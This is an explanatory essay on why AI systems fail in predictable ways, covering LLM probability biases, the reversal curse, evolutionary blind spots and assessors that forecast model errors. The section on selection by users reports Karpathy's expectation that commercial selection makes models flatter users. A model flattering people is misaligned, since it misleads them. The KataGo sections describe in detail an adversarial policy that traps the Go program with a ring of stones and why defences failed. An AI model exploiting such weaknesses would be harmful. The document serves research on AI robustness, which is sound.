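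Some of the effect also appeared in the length of o1's reasoning. On all four tasks that varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more tokens to join second letters than first letters, with almost the same accuracy. The common and rare versions of Pig Latin, sorting and the two formulas took about the same number of tokens.

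A user could treat unusually long reasoning as a sign that the question is hard for the model. But the comparison uses median lengths for groups of questions, so it doesn't show how well length predicts an error on a single question.

### Tests on newer models

A language model has to distinguish unusual events from impossible ones, and text statistics are a poor guide to the difference. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested this with pairs of sentences that differ in one word. In one pair, either an explorer or a brake gives a car a parking ticket. Only the explorer could do this, but "brake" is the word more closely related to cars and parking.

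A model counted as right if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%. On pairs like this one, all the models tested, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo, scored at or below chance. They did much better when the impossible word was also unrelated to the sentence.

In the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models improved on the other comparisons but never rose above chance on this one. The models also gave more frequent words higher probabilities whether or not the words made sense, as McCoy and colleagues would expect.

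The experiment was limited to models trained only on next-token prediction, 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin pairs, and one kind of impossibility, in which an object does something only a living thing can do. A chatbot that can reason before answering may well reject the brake. Still, the car wash question has a similar structure. A distance of 50 metres is usually associated with walking, and the models that Li and colleagues tested followed that association even when it made the errand impossible.

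Rare words can also affect judgments of grammar. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models recognise the grammatical sentence in a pair as the words in it become rarer. On one construction involving words such as "himself", the average accuracy of six models on yes-or-no questions fell from 90.5% to 72.6%. But the drop depends on how the models are tested. For a construction with "there", yes-or-no accuracy fell from 88.5% to 76.1%, while accuracy measured by comparing the two sentences' probabilities was 86.0% with common words and 88.6% with the rarest. So the models hadn't simply lost the rule when the words were rare.

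*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) also used shift ciphers, but gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters instead of encoded messages and asked which shift had produced them. No shift is more likely than any other for a random string, but every model preferred some shifts. This supports the idea that models have preferences that can fill in for missing evidence. However, the preferences differed between models, and they should have been similar if they came only from how often each shift appears on the Internet.

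*Rashid* (2026) tests GPT-5.1, the most recent large model in this group of studies, on Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French texts enciphered by replacing each letter with another. The model had to identify the original language, and it consistently guessed English. English is the most common language online, so the guess fits the account based on output probability. But the instructions also asked for a translation into English, and mentioning the language may have been enough to suggest it. McCoy and colleagues had seen GPT-4 make this kind of error, for example by decoding "This decision" as "This decryption" after a prompt about ciphers.

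None of these studies repeats the controlled comparisons on a leading 2026 model. The evidence that probability affects language models is broad, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in the systems most people now use.

### Counting letters

Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", which has three. The usual explanation is tokenisation. A model receives a word as one or a few tokens, which don't show its spelling, so the model has to learn from other text which letters each token contains. If this is right, models should make mistakes on any task that depends on the letters inside words, and fewer mistakes when the user puts spaces between the letters.

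When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are single tokens, it got 99.9% right, which shows that it had learned the spellings. Tokenisation could still be a cause of the counting errors, because writing letters one after another is easier than counting them all without writing anything down.

Their counting experiment suggests an additional cause. They asked GPT-4 to count lists of 1 to 100 items, either letters or whole words, and it had trouble with both. Tokenisation hides letters from the model, but that doesn't explain its trouble with words. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the correct number appears in web text (rank correlations of 0.84 for words and 0.88 for letters) than with the size of the number (0.70 and 0.76).

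GPT-4 counted much more accurately when the right answer was a common number than when it was a rarer number one or two higher or lower. Comparing numbers this close together separates the effect of frequency from that of size. In one pair of examples, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters, then answered 30 again when there were 29.

Karpathy (2026) writes in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* that the strawberry question "has now been patched", but success on one famous question could mean only that developers trained on it. The reasoning model o1 scored 99.9% on joining the second letters of words, which is better evidence that reasoning models can identify letters, because the task requires finding a particular letter in every word. A model can make a word's letters visible as tokens by writing them out before counting them, so the tokenisation explanation predicts errors mainly when a model answers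 at once.

### Recalling a fact in reverse

Next-token prediction also gives a reason to expect memories that work in only one direction. If the training text contains "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", training raises this probability:

P(Mary Lee Pfeiffer | Tom Cruise's mother is)

That step doesn't directly raise the probability of "Tom Cruise" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is". Bayes' rule would link the two if the model's probabilities were all consistent with one another, but the training objective doesn't enforce consistency on sentences that never appear in the training data.

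In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues trained models further on facts about invented people, always with the name and the description in the same order. The models could answer questions that followed that order but almost never questions that reversed it. GPT-4 named a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

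The celebrity result could instead arise because the parents are obscure and their names rarely appear in the training text. The invented facts are stronger evidence, since the experimenters controlled how often each name appeared. The name "Tom Cruise" is also far more probable text than his mother's name, so output probability would suggest that the reverse question is easier. Analyzing the training therefore leads to opposite predictions, with no way to tell beforehand which effect will be larger.

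The failure occurs when a model has to recall a fact from training. Berglund and colleagues found that models could reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so a chatbot can often avoid the problem by searching the web. A reasoning model could also get around it by listing likely actors and recalling each one's mother. The Tom Cruise question no longer works as a test, because articles about the reversal curse now give the fact in both orders. A fair test needs facts that appear in only one order in the training text. The argument from next-token prediction still holds for those facts.

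### What developers can check and choose to train

A full analysis of models that also go through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has to consider what this training rewards. In *Verifiability*, a blog post from November 2025, Karpathy argues that AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a program can check. A model can practise such a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward. He expects rapid progress in mathematics, code and puzzles, and slower progress in creative work, strategy, and tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

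In his 2026 talk at Sequoia Ascent, Karpathy added a second condition, that laboratories have to care about the task. In his example, chess, moves were just as easy to check for GPT-3.5 as for GPT-4, but GPT-4 played much better. He attributes this to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI decided to include.

The claim implies that a model can only get better at tasks without checkable answers by imitating text, by learning from people's preferences, or through skills that carry over from tasks it has practised. Progress on these tasks should therefore be slower, and the effects of probability that McCoy and colleagues found should last longer. If a program can check one part of a task, that part should improve faster than the rest. Models should also be weak at tasks that are easy to check but that no laboratory has a reason to train them on.

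Karpathy's experience with code fits the prediction about partial checks. Tests can show that a program works, but not that it is well written. He describes code from recent models as working but often bloated, repetitive and brittle, and he could not get a model to keep simplifying a small program of his. This is one programmer's experience, and he is also the one proposing the theory.

The car wash question is easy to check, since a program only has to look for the word "drive", but it may be a task that nobody trained models to do. Karpathy himself uses it as an example. About three months before the question spread, his post had listed common sense among the areas that would lag, so this was a prediction and not only an explanation, though a very broad one. Li and colleagues tested models on five kinds of unstated requirement, and the models did much worse when an object had to be at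 the destination than on the other four. All five kinds involve common sense, and the theory does not explain the difference.

Other evidence counts against a strict version of the claim. OpenAI has not published the tasks it used to train o1, but joining the second letters of words seems unlikely to have been one of them. If it wasn't, the jump from 3% to 99.9% came from practice on other tasks. Skills can evidently carry over to checkable tasks that no laboratory cares about, which makes it harder to predict where the gaps will be.

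In the experiment with Boston Consulting Group, GPT-4 raised the ratings of the consultants' creative work, which no program could check, and lowered their accuracy on a case with a right answer. This result also counts against the claim if the claim is about ability rather than progress. It doesn't contradict Karpathy's account of newer models, because OpenAI released GPT-4 before reinforcement learning with checkable rewards became common. But it does show that imitation and preference training can produce good work without an automatic check.

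The line between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check is also blurred. Karpathy says that almost everything can be made checkable to some extent, and suggests that a group of models could judge writing. The theory would then fit whether models fell behind at writing, because writing is hard to check, or caught up, because someone had found a way to check it. A fair test would classify tasks beforehand, pair easy-to-check tasks with hard-to-check ones of similar difficulty and commercial value, and follow the same pairs through several generations of models.

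### Predictions and stories told afterwards

Biologists have faced this problem before. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised colleagues who explained every trait of an organism as an adaptation. They argued that biologists can easily invent a use for a trait and, when that explanation fails, invent another without doubting that the trait is an adaptation. A trait may also be a by-product. Gould and Lewontin gave the example of the tapered spaces between the arches that support the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Any dome on arches leaves such spaces, but the mosaics in these fit so well that the spaces look purpose-built.

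McCoy and colleagues cite this criticism and accept that explanations from a system's goal can be incomplete or misleading. For example, suppose a model says "strawberry" has two r's. Tokenisation may have hidden a letter. The model may also have answered "two" because it is a more common number than "three", or repeated an answer from advice on whether "berry" has one r or two. Each explanation starts from the model's training and fits the error, so a single wrong answer isn't enough to tell which is correct.

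The sorting results in *Embers of Autoregression* are much harder to dismiss, because someone who merely expected the model to be bad at sorting backwards would have been wrong about numbers. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions descending order for numbers only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. If models do better on tasks that are more common in their training text, the order should matter a lot for words and little or not at all for numbers. GPT-4 scored 80% when sorting words alphabetically and 32% in reverse, but 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

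The prediction that "owl" would turn into "own" was similarly risky, because it specified which wrong answer the model would give. The counting result falls in between. Other researchers had already reported that GPT-4 counted badly, but the link to the frequency of the correct number was new. A paper can't prove that its predictions came before its data, but another team working at the same time found the same pattern with different tasks. For example, models did worse at predicting the output of Python code when told to number list items from 1 instead of Python's usual 0.

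In one result that did not fit the prediction, GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with rot-13, even though rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents, with more explanations of ciphers and fewer forum posts. That may be true, but OpenAI has not published the training text, so nobody outside the company can check it. Gould and Lewontin complained about defending a theory with untested explanations like this one.

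The study of o1 is open to the same complaint. McCoy and colleagues wrote that training for reasoning might make o1 less sensitive to probability, and that next-token prediction might keep it sensitive. They found some of both effects and concluded that the results were consistent with their approach, but almost any mixture would have been. To make a prediction that could fail, they would have needed to estimate how much each kind of training contributes, which they could not do because o1's training is secret.

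*Embers of Autoregression* lists eleven effects of training, including social bias, sensitivity to wording and trouble with tokenisation. The paper tests three in depth and draws partly on earlier studies for the rest, so many of those failures were known before the paper explained them. The list does not include the reversal curse, although it follows from the training objective in a few steps and became public the same month as the paper. A failure that is predictable from training can still surprise researchers if none of them has thought to test for it.

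## How training differs from natural selection

People also learn from a limited range of examples, yet nobody expects someone who can solve olympiad problems to forget that the car has to be at the car wash. Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, attributes the difference to the pressures that shaped each kind of intelligence. His argument has three premises:

1. Animals have to handle many different tasks, some of them against active opponents.
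2. Failure at any of these tasks can kill them.
3. A language model that fails at one task loses very little in training.

He concludes that natural selection pushes animals to be generally competent, and he expects models to have gaps that animals lack. For example, he thinks models miscount the r's in "strawberry" because, for a model, "failing to do a task does not mean death".

### Averages, products and worst cases

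A single failure costs a model little because training usually minimises an average:

average loss = Σ p(x) × loss(x)

Here p(x) is how often input x appears in training, and loss(x) is the penalty for the model's answer to it. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, getting every question of one kind wrong lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points when that kind makes up one input in 10,000. A change that caused this failure but raised accuracy on everything else by 0.02 points would still count as an improvement.

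The long-run growth of a lineage is a product. If w is the factor by which the lineage grows in one generation, then

size after T generations = starting size × w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T

A lineage that multiplies by 1.1 in each of ten generations ends up 2.59 times as large. One that multiplies by 1.3 in nine generations and by 0 in the other goes extinct, although its average growth factor is higher.

Under a worst-case objective, a system's score depends only on its largest loss on any input. The table compares the same lineages under all three standards.

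| Growth factors over ten generations | Average | Product | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 in all ten | 1.10 | 2.59 | 1.1 |
| 1.3 in nine, 0 in one | 1.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 in nine, 0.5 in one | 1.22 | 5.30 | 0.5 |

The lineage in the last row loses half its members in one generation and still grows to twice the size of the steady one. It would still end up larger if more than about a quarter of its members survived that generation. So natural selection doesn't work like a worst-case objective. It severely penalises extinction, but a lineage with a serious weakness can still do well if enough of its members survive.

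The effect on the lineage also depends on whether the deaths happen all at once. If the dangerous condition kills a tenth of the lineage in every generation, rather than the whole lineage in one generation out of ten, the lineage grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 each generation and is 4.81 times as large after ten. A failure can therefore kill every individual that makes it and still reduce the lineage's growth factor only in proportion to how often it happens. Failures in training also count in proportion to how often they happen. This considerably weakens Karpathy's second premise.

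Next-token pretraining is also closer to the multiplicative case than his contrast suggests. Minimising its average logarithmic loss is the same as maximising the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in the text. A single probability of zero would make the product zero, just as one generation without offspring ends a lineage.

In practice, language models never give a token a probability of exactly zero, so a rare error adds little to the average loss. If a model gives the right token a probability of one in a million in one context out of 10,000, its average loss rises by 13.8/10,000, or about 0.0014. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards typically maximises the plain average of successes, so Karpathy's contrast fits that stage of training best.

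### Blind spots in animals

In 1983, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, whose brown, dimpled glass resembles a female's wing cases. One male kept trying while ants bit him. These beetles are good at finding real females, but they fail on bottles repeatedly and without hesitation, much as most chatbots did on the car wash question.

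Biologists call the bottle a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated version of a natural signal that triggers a stronger response than the real thing. Niko Tinbergen had found the same effect in birds decades earlier. An oystercatcher would try to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than its own. A rule such as "choose the bigger egg" works well when all the eggs in the nest are real.

Selection could not have prepared the beetles for bottles, because their ancestors never encountered any. This is evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that worked in an earlier environment fails in a changed one. Newly hatched sea turtles have the same problem. They crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which for millions of years was usually the sea but may now be the lights of a hotel.

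Other gaps have lasted a very long time because they do little harm. In the checker shadow illusion, a square inside a shadow looks much lighter than a square outside it, although both are the same grey. The visual system corrects for shadows, which helps people recognise objects in changing light. The squares still look different even after someone has measured them, but this error has harmed almost nobody. The eye's blind spot has lasted for similar reasons.

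Natural selection doesn't always close a gap, even when an opponent exploits it. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of other birds, and many of these hosts have evolved to throw out eggs that look wrong. Yet a reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs pointed out in 1979 that the cuckoo has more at stake than the host. A cuckoo that fails to fool a host leaves no offspring, while a host that is fooled usually loses one brood and can breed again. Many hosts also never encounter a cuckoo.

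Animals also have blind spots, which tend to occur where a condition is new, rare or survivable. Karpathy's comparison can still hold as a matter of degree, because animals may have fewer gaps than models in tasks their ancestors faced constantly, such as walking on uneven ground or noticing a predator.

### How much human ability comes from selection

Many of the tasks on which people expect models to do better are too recent for natural selection to have directly shaped human ability at them. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and cars are little more than a century old. People can count letters and plan a trip to the car wash because they learned to.

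In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope explains how learning within a lifetime could matter more than selection. Pope was arguing against the claim that AI systems will suddenly leap ahead in ability as humans once did, but the explanation applies here too. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes reach the next generation. Humans also use culture to pass on part of what they learn.

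Pope estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genes once. Even if people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture would accumulate knowledge roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution. Pope therefore attributes the breadth of human ability to this accumulated knowledge, not to a change in the brain.

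The figures are very rough because they treat one update in a brain and one generation of selection as comparable steps, and they assume a value for the share that survives. But the direction seems right, because people have learned to read, drive and program with much the same genes as their ancestors who did none of these things.

If Pope is right, the threat of death is a poor explanation for why people can do things that models can't. Language models learn from the written part of human culture, so they should acquire much of the same breadth. They would likely have gaps where people seldom write down what they know, perhaps including the fact that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

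Models also don't keep learning as people do throughout their lives. Someone who walks to the car wash and finds they left the car at home is unlikely to do it twice. Karpathy points out that a language model starts from fixed weights (the parameters that training adjusts). It can therefore repeat an error for millions of users until its developer changes the model or its instructions.

Pope's account also limits what we can learn about models from evolutionary mismatch. A model that fails on unfamiliar inputs learned in one environment and was then used in another. A person born today inherits genes from people who lived in a different environment, but learns in the current one. Pope compares people then and now to two separate training runs of the same system. Turtle hatchlings are a closer match for a model with fixed weights, because they crawl towards the light on their first night above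 ground, before they have had any chance to learn better.

### KataGo's weakness in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board wins. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program far stronger than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself. If active opponents remove blind spots, KataGo should have very few. Because it plays only one game, it is a test of the effect of opponents but not of having many different tasks.

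KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. Before choosing a move, the program examines possible continuations, and the number it examines is its "visits". At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to the network's parameters. The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into ending the game while KataGo was behind. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another attacker.

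The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. Trained with about 14% as much computation as KataGo, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

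KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. Often the estimate fell sharply only one move before KataGo lost the ring of stones. Yet the attacker plays ordinary Go so badly that human amateurs can beat it.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player and co-author of the paper, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games under standard conditions against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have used the same attack to beat several other leading Go programs. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019.

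### Why self-play missed it

When a program plays against itself, its opponent has the same blind spots. Both sides underestimate how vulnerable a ring is, so neither tries to surround one, and the mistake goes unpunished. David Wu, who created KataGo, adds in a comment on the LessWrong post *Beyond the Board* that rings are rare in self-play. The network practices other fights between large groups often, but what it learns there doesn't carry over well to rings.

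Another comment, under the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*, suggests that the network may judge a group's safety with a simple method that passes counts of adjacent empty points from stone to stone. This method would work in more than 99.9% of positions. A more accurate one would improve average performance very little, so training would do little to favor it. The commenter was a little over 70% confident that this, or something like it, was the main cause of the network's errors.

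Wu gives a similar example in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group survives if it surrounds two separate empty points, known as eyes. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by counting how many of its four diagonal points the opponent holds, but this shortcut can fail when the group forms a loop. Beginners make the same mistake, but generally understand the exception once someone explains it.

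### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from hand-made positions containing rings. Within months, KataGo was beating the original attacker almost every time. But when Wang and colleagues trained that attacker further, it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. The first repeated the cycle of attack and defence for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's practice games in each round played against the latest attacker. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a transformer, which can compare distant points directly. The table also includes a result from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research by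 the institute FAR.AI.

| Version of KataGo or defence | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
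| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

Every attacker in the table used some form of ring. The win rates show that no defence held against an attacker trained to beat it, but they can't be used to rank the defences because the attackers had different amounts of training. Pelrine also beat the December 2023 version and the transformer by hand.

To a person, the rings differ only in detail, and someone who can defend against one can defend against them all, but KataGo had to learn them almost one by one. After nine rounds, it won nearly all its games against the nine attackers it had trained against. But a tenth attacker, which made a ring around a very small group, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. In the interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that there are so many possible combinations that it will always get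 some wrong. He considers the underlying research problem unsolved.

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo would needlessly give away two stones, predicting that it could capture one back, even though the recapture would have broken a rule against repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu reports that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the rule. The version of the rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, so the network seems to have learned to ignore which version applies.

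The defences did make attacks harder. Two new attackers that had not been trained against the intermediate versions won 81% and 91% of games against KataGo after its nine rounds of training, with KataGo using 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5%. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them, so faster ways to find attacks might make this approach work better.

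A different kind of network may also help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers and reduced their measure of vulnerability to the ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But they measured this on 24 recorded games and did not train a new attacker against their network. Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that one would have done better.

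KataGo began switching its practice games to transformer networks in August 2026. All the tests described here predate those networks, so the win rates may not apply to the current version.

Adversarial pressure therefore seems to remove the weaknesses that opponents exploit during training. A copy of a program exploits few of that program's weaknesses, and a single attacker tends to settle on the first method that works. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a more varied population of opponents, which would be closer to what many animals face. Even that might not be enough, because reed warblers have faced cuckoos for a very long time and can still be fooled by them.

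### Selection by users

Language models arguably do face selection after training, because users complain about bad answers and can switch to a competitor. Karpathy makes part of this point when he writes that developers increasingly choose between versions of a model by testing which one keeps more people using it. He calls the overall process "commercial evolution", but he expects it to produce flattery, because users reward answers they like.

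Users have difficulty penalizing a model's blind spots because the wrong answers look fine. A user who never finds out about an error has no reason to complain, and may even rate the answer highly. Among the consultants who worked with GPT-4, using AI raised the ratings of even the wrong recommendations.

Rare errors are hard to detect even when users do notice them. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model on a million conversations each, and users complain about 1% of them. A blind spot that affects one conversation in 10,000 raises the complaint rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two versions is

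√(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.00014

This is 0.014 percentage points, so random variation would usually hide the blind spot even if every affected user complained.

Competition helps only if some competitor does better. Most of the models Wunderlich tested gave the wrong answer, to walk to the car wash, so most people who switched models would have got the same answer.

A failure can become famous even if it rarely occurs in ordinary use. Public embarrassment then gives the developer a reason to fix it, even if the fix barely improves average performance. But the complaint is about one example, and the history of the Go program KataGo suggests that training on known examples can leave close variants unsolved.

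### When training misses its own objective

The whole comparison assumes that a training objective reveals how the trained model will behave. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, question this. They define the objective satisfaction assumption as the belief that training produces a model that does as well as possible on its objective across all the situations it will meet:

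f ∈ argmin L

Here f is the trained model, L is its average loss over those situations, and argmin L is the set of functions for which that loss is lowest. They split the distance between f and the best possible function into three errors:

- The approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent every function.
- The estimation error arises because developers train on a finite sample of examples and not on everything the model will meet.
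- The optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best parameters for that sample.

Maier and colleagues argue that all three errors occur in practice, so a trained model almost certainly fails to satisfy its objective. They also say that none of the three can be negative, which isn't quite right. Stopping training early can produce a model that does better on new data than the one that best fits the sample, which makes the optimisation error negative. Their conclusion still holds because the sum of the three can't be negative.

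For example, the Go program KataGo can lose its rings of stones to an opponent that amateurs can beat. Its training objective is mainly to win, so it has this weakness because training did not fully achieve the objective.

Training on average loss doesn't by itself create gaps in what a network learns. Even an error on one input in 10,000 raises the average a little, so the function with the lowest possible average makes no avoidable error on any input that ever occurs, however rare. Averaging does affect which errors remain when data, network size and training time run out, and these are mostly errors on rare inputs.

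The estimation error matters most for blind spots, because many functions fit the same sample. Maier and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learns to recognise insects from photographs in which they nearly always sit on leaves. The model may learn to associate leaves with insects and then fail when an insect appears elsewhere. Nothing in the training data would have discouraged this shortcut, just as nothing in the jewel beetles' past discouraged them from mating with shiny brown objects.

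Animals don't maximise their fitness perfectly either, so this argument gives no reason to think that evolution leaves fewer gaps than training does.

### Which predictions hold up

The comparison supports looking for simple rules that almost always work in training, and then for the unusual cases where they fail. KataGo's treatment of rings fits this pattern, as do the beetles and the photographs of insects. The car wash question probably does too, since walking is nearly always sensible for a 50-metre trip.

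It also suggests that an opponent trained against a finished model should find weaknesses that ordinary use doesn't. In Go, finding one took a few months' worth of computation on a small cluster, after years of public use had revealed nothing. Because a model's parameters stay fixed between versions, an input that exploits a weakness should keep working once someone has found it.

There is much less support for the claims that animals and people lack such gaps, or that adversarial training will remove them from models. The comparison is also little help in predicting where a gap will be. In 2019, someone who understood both natural selection and self-play could reasonably have guessed that KataGo had a serious weakness somewhere, but would have had no particular reason to suspect rings of stones.

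## Predicting failures from test results

A few games against the right opponent would have exposed KataGo's weakness with rings. Test results are also the most direct evidence of a language model's weaknesses. A developer who has a model's results on thousands of questions can try to predict which new questions it will get wrong.

A model's average score on a test does little to predict which questions it will get wrong. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics exam. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that this figure doesn't show whether the model will solve a particular AIME question, even one known to be very easy or very hard. A forecast based only on the average gives every question the same 79.8% chance of being solved. This forecast is perfectly calibrated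 on the exam itself, but its AUROC is only 0.5, which means it is no better than chance at separating the questions the model solves from those it fails.

### Assessors

To predict whether a model will succeed on a task, an assessor takes some features x of the task and returns an estimate of

P(v = 1 | x)

where v is 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. To build one, a developer runs the model on many questions with known answers, records which it got right, and trains the assessor on that record.

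The features can include anything available before the model answers. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for assessors, forbids using the model's output. An assessor that never sees the answer can't be misled by a persuasive wrong one, and its users can avoid running the model on questions it will probably fail. The benchmark does allow assessors to use the model's internal activity as it reads the question, although its own baseline assessors don't.

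People are not good at predicting when a model will fail. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance. Models can instead estimate their own success, but those in earlier experiments were mostly overconfident.

### Demand and ability profiles

An assessor can work on unfamiliar tasks only if its features mean the same thing there as on the tasks in its training record. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (*Nature*, April 2026) use features that describe how much a question demands of whoever answers it.

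"General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power" introduces 18 rubrics for rating questions, each with levels from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, meaning how unlikely it is that the question has appeared before, and volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need to answer. These two can make a question harder without requiring more ability. A question's levels on all 18 rubrics form its demand profile. A nineteenth number is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

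Each level is roughly ten times harder than the one before. A group of 10 people should have a better than 95% chance of including someone who can answer a level 1 question, and a level 4 question would require a group of 10,000 for the same chance.

GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, Zhou and colleagues had five people rate a sample and resolve their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Predictions were almost the same when DeepSeek-V3 rated the questions instead.

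The next step is to measure a model's abilities on the same scales. For each ability, Zhou and colleagues plot the model's success rate at each demand level and fit a falling S-shaped curve:

P(success at level d) = 1 / (1 + e^(c(d − a)))

Here c is the steepness of the curve and a is the ability, the level at which the model succeeds half the time. To keep other difficulties out of the curve, they use a question only if it demands no more of anything else than of the ability in question. (They calculate the ability as the area under the curve, which is usually about the same.)

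Unlike an average score, an ability is meant not to depend on which questions the tester includes. For example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge, and its average score on the 3,785 questions used to measure that ability is 62%. If a tester repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times each, the average would fall below 40%, but the ability would stay the same because the success rate at each difficulty level would not change.

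Suppose a model's levels on four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question demands levels of (0, 4, 1, 0). The model exceeds the first, third and fourth demands, but its second ability is 2 and the question requires 4. It would succeed half the time if the question demanded level 2 of that ability, so it should usually fail at level 4. The comparison gives a reason for the predicted failure. It also predicts that the model would do better if its second ability rose to 4 or if someone rewrote the question to demand less of that ability.

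The prediction is less certain when a formula has to combine all the abilities into one probability. Zhou and colleagues tried a simple one that needs no training. It converts each difference between ability and demand into a probability, using the curve above with a steepness of 1, and then averages the results. In the example the four probabilities are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their ordinary average is 67%, and their geometric mean, which gives more weight to low values, is 52%. Only the lowest value by itself clearly predicts failure. (The full formula also includes the chance of guessing right.)

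Averaging makes sense if strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, as when someone recognises a friend by voice in poor light. Otherwise, it makes sense to take the lowest value. The best average Zhou and colleagues found was slightly less sensitive to low values than the geometric mean, but they got better results by training an assessor to combine the demands.

### Familiar tasks, new tasks and new benchmarks

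For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on the 18 demand levels and the chance of guessing wrong. They compared it with two assessors that use the question's wording. One was a random forest that used the average of the question's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model further trained to predict success from the full text.

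The familiar questions came from tasks also in the assessor's training data. The harder tests used whole tasks or whole benchmarks that were left out of training. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. Calibration error is in percentage points.

| Assessor | AUROC, familiar tasks | Calibration error | AUROC, new tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
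| Demand levels | 0.84 | 1.1 | 0.81 | 2.2 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 3.2 | 0.74 | 4.7 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 4.3 | 0.79 | 7.5 |

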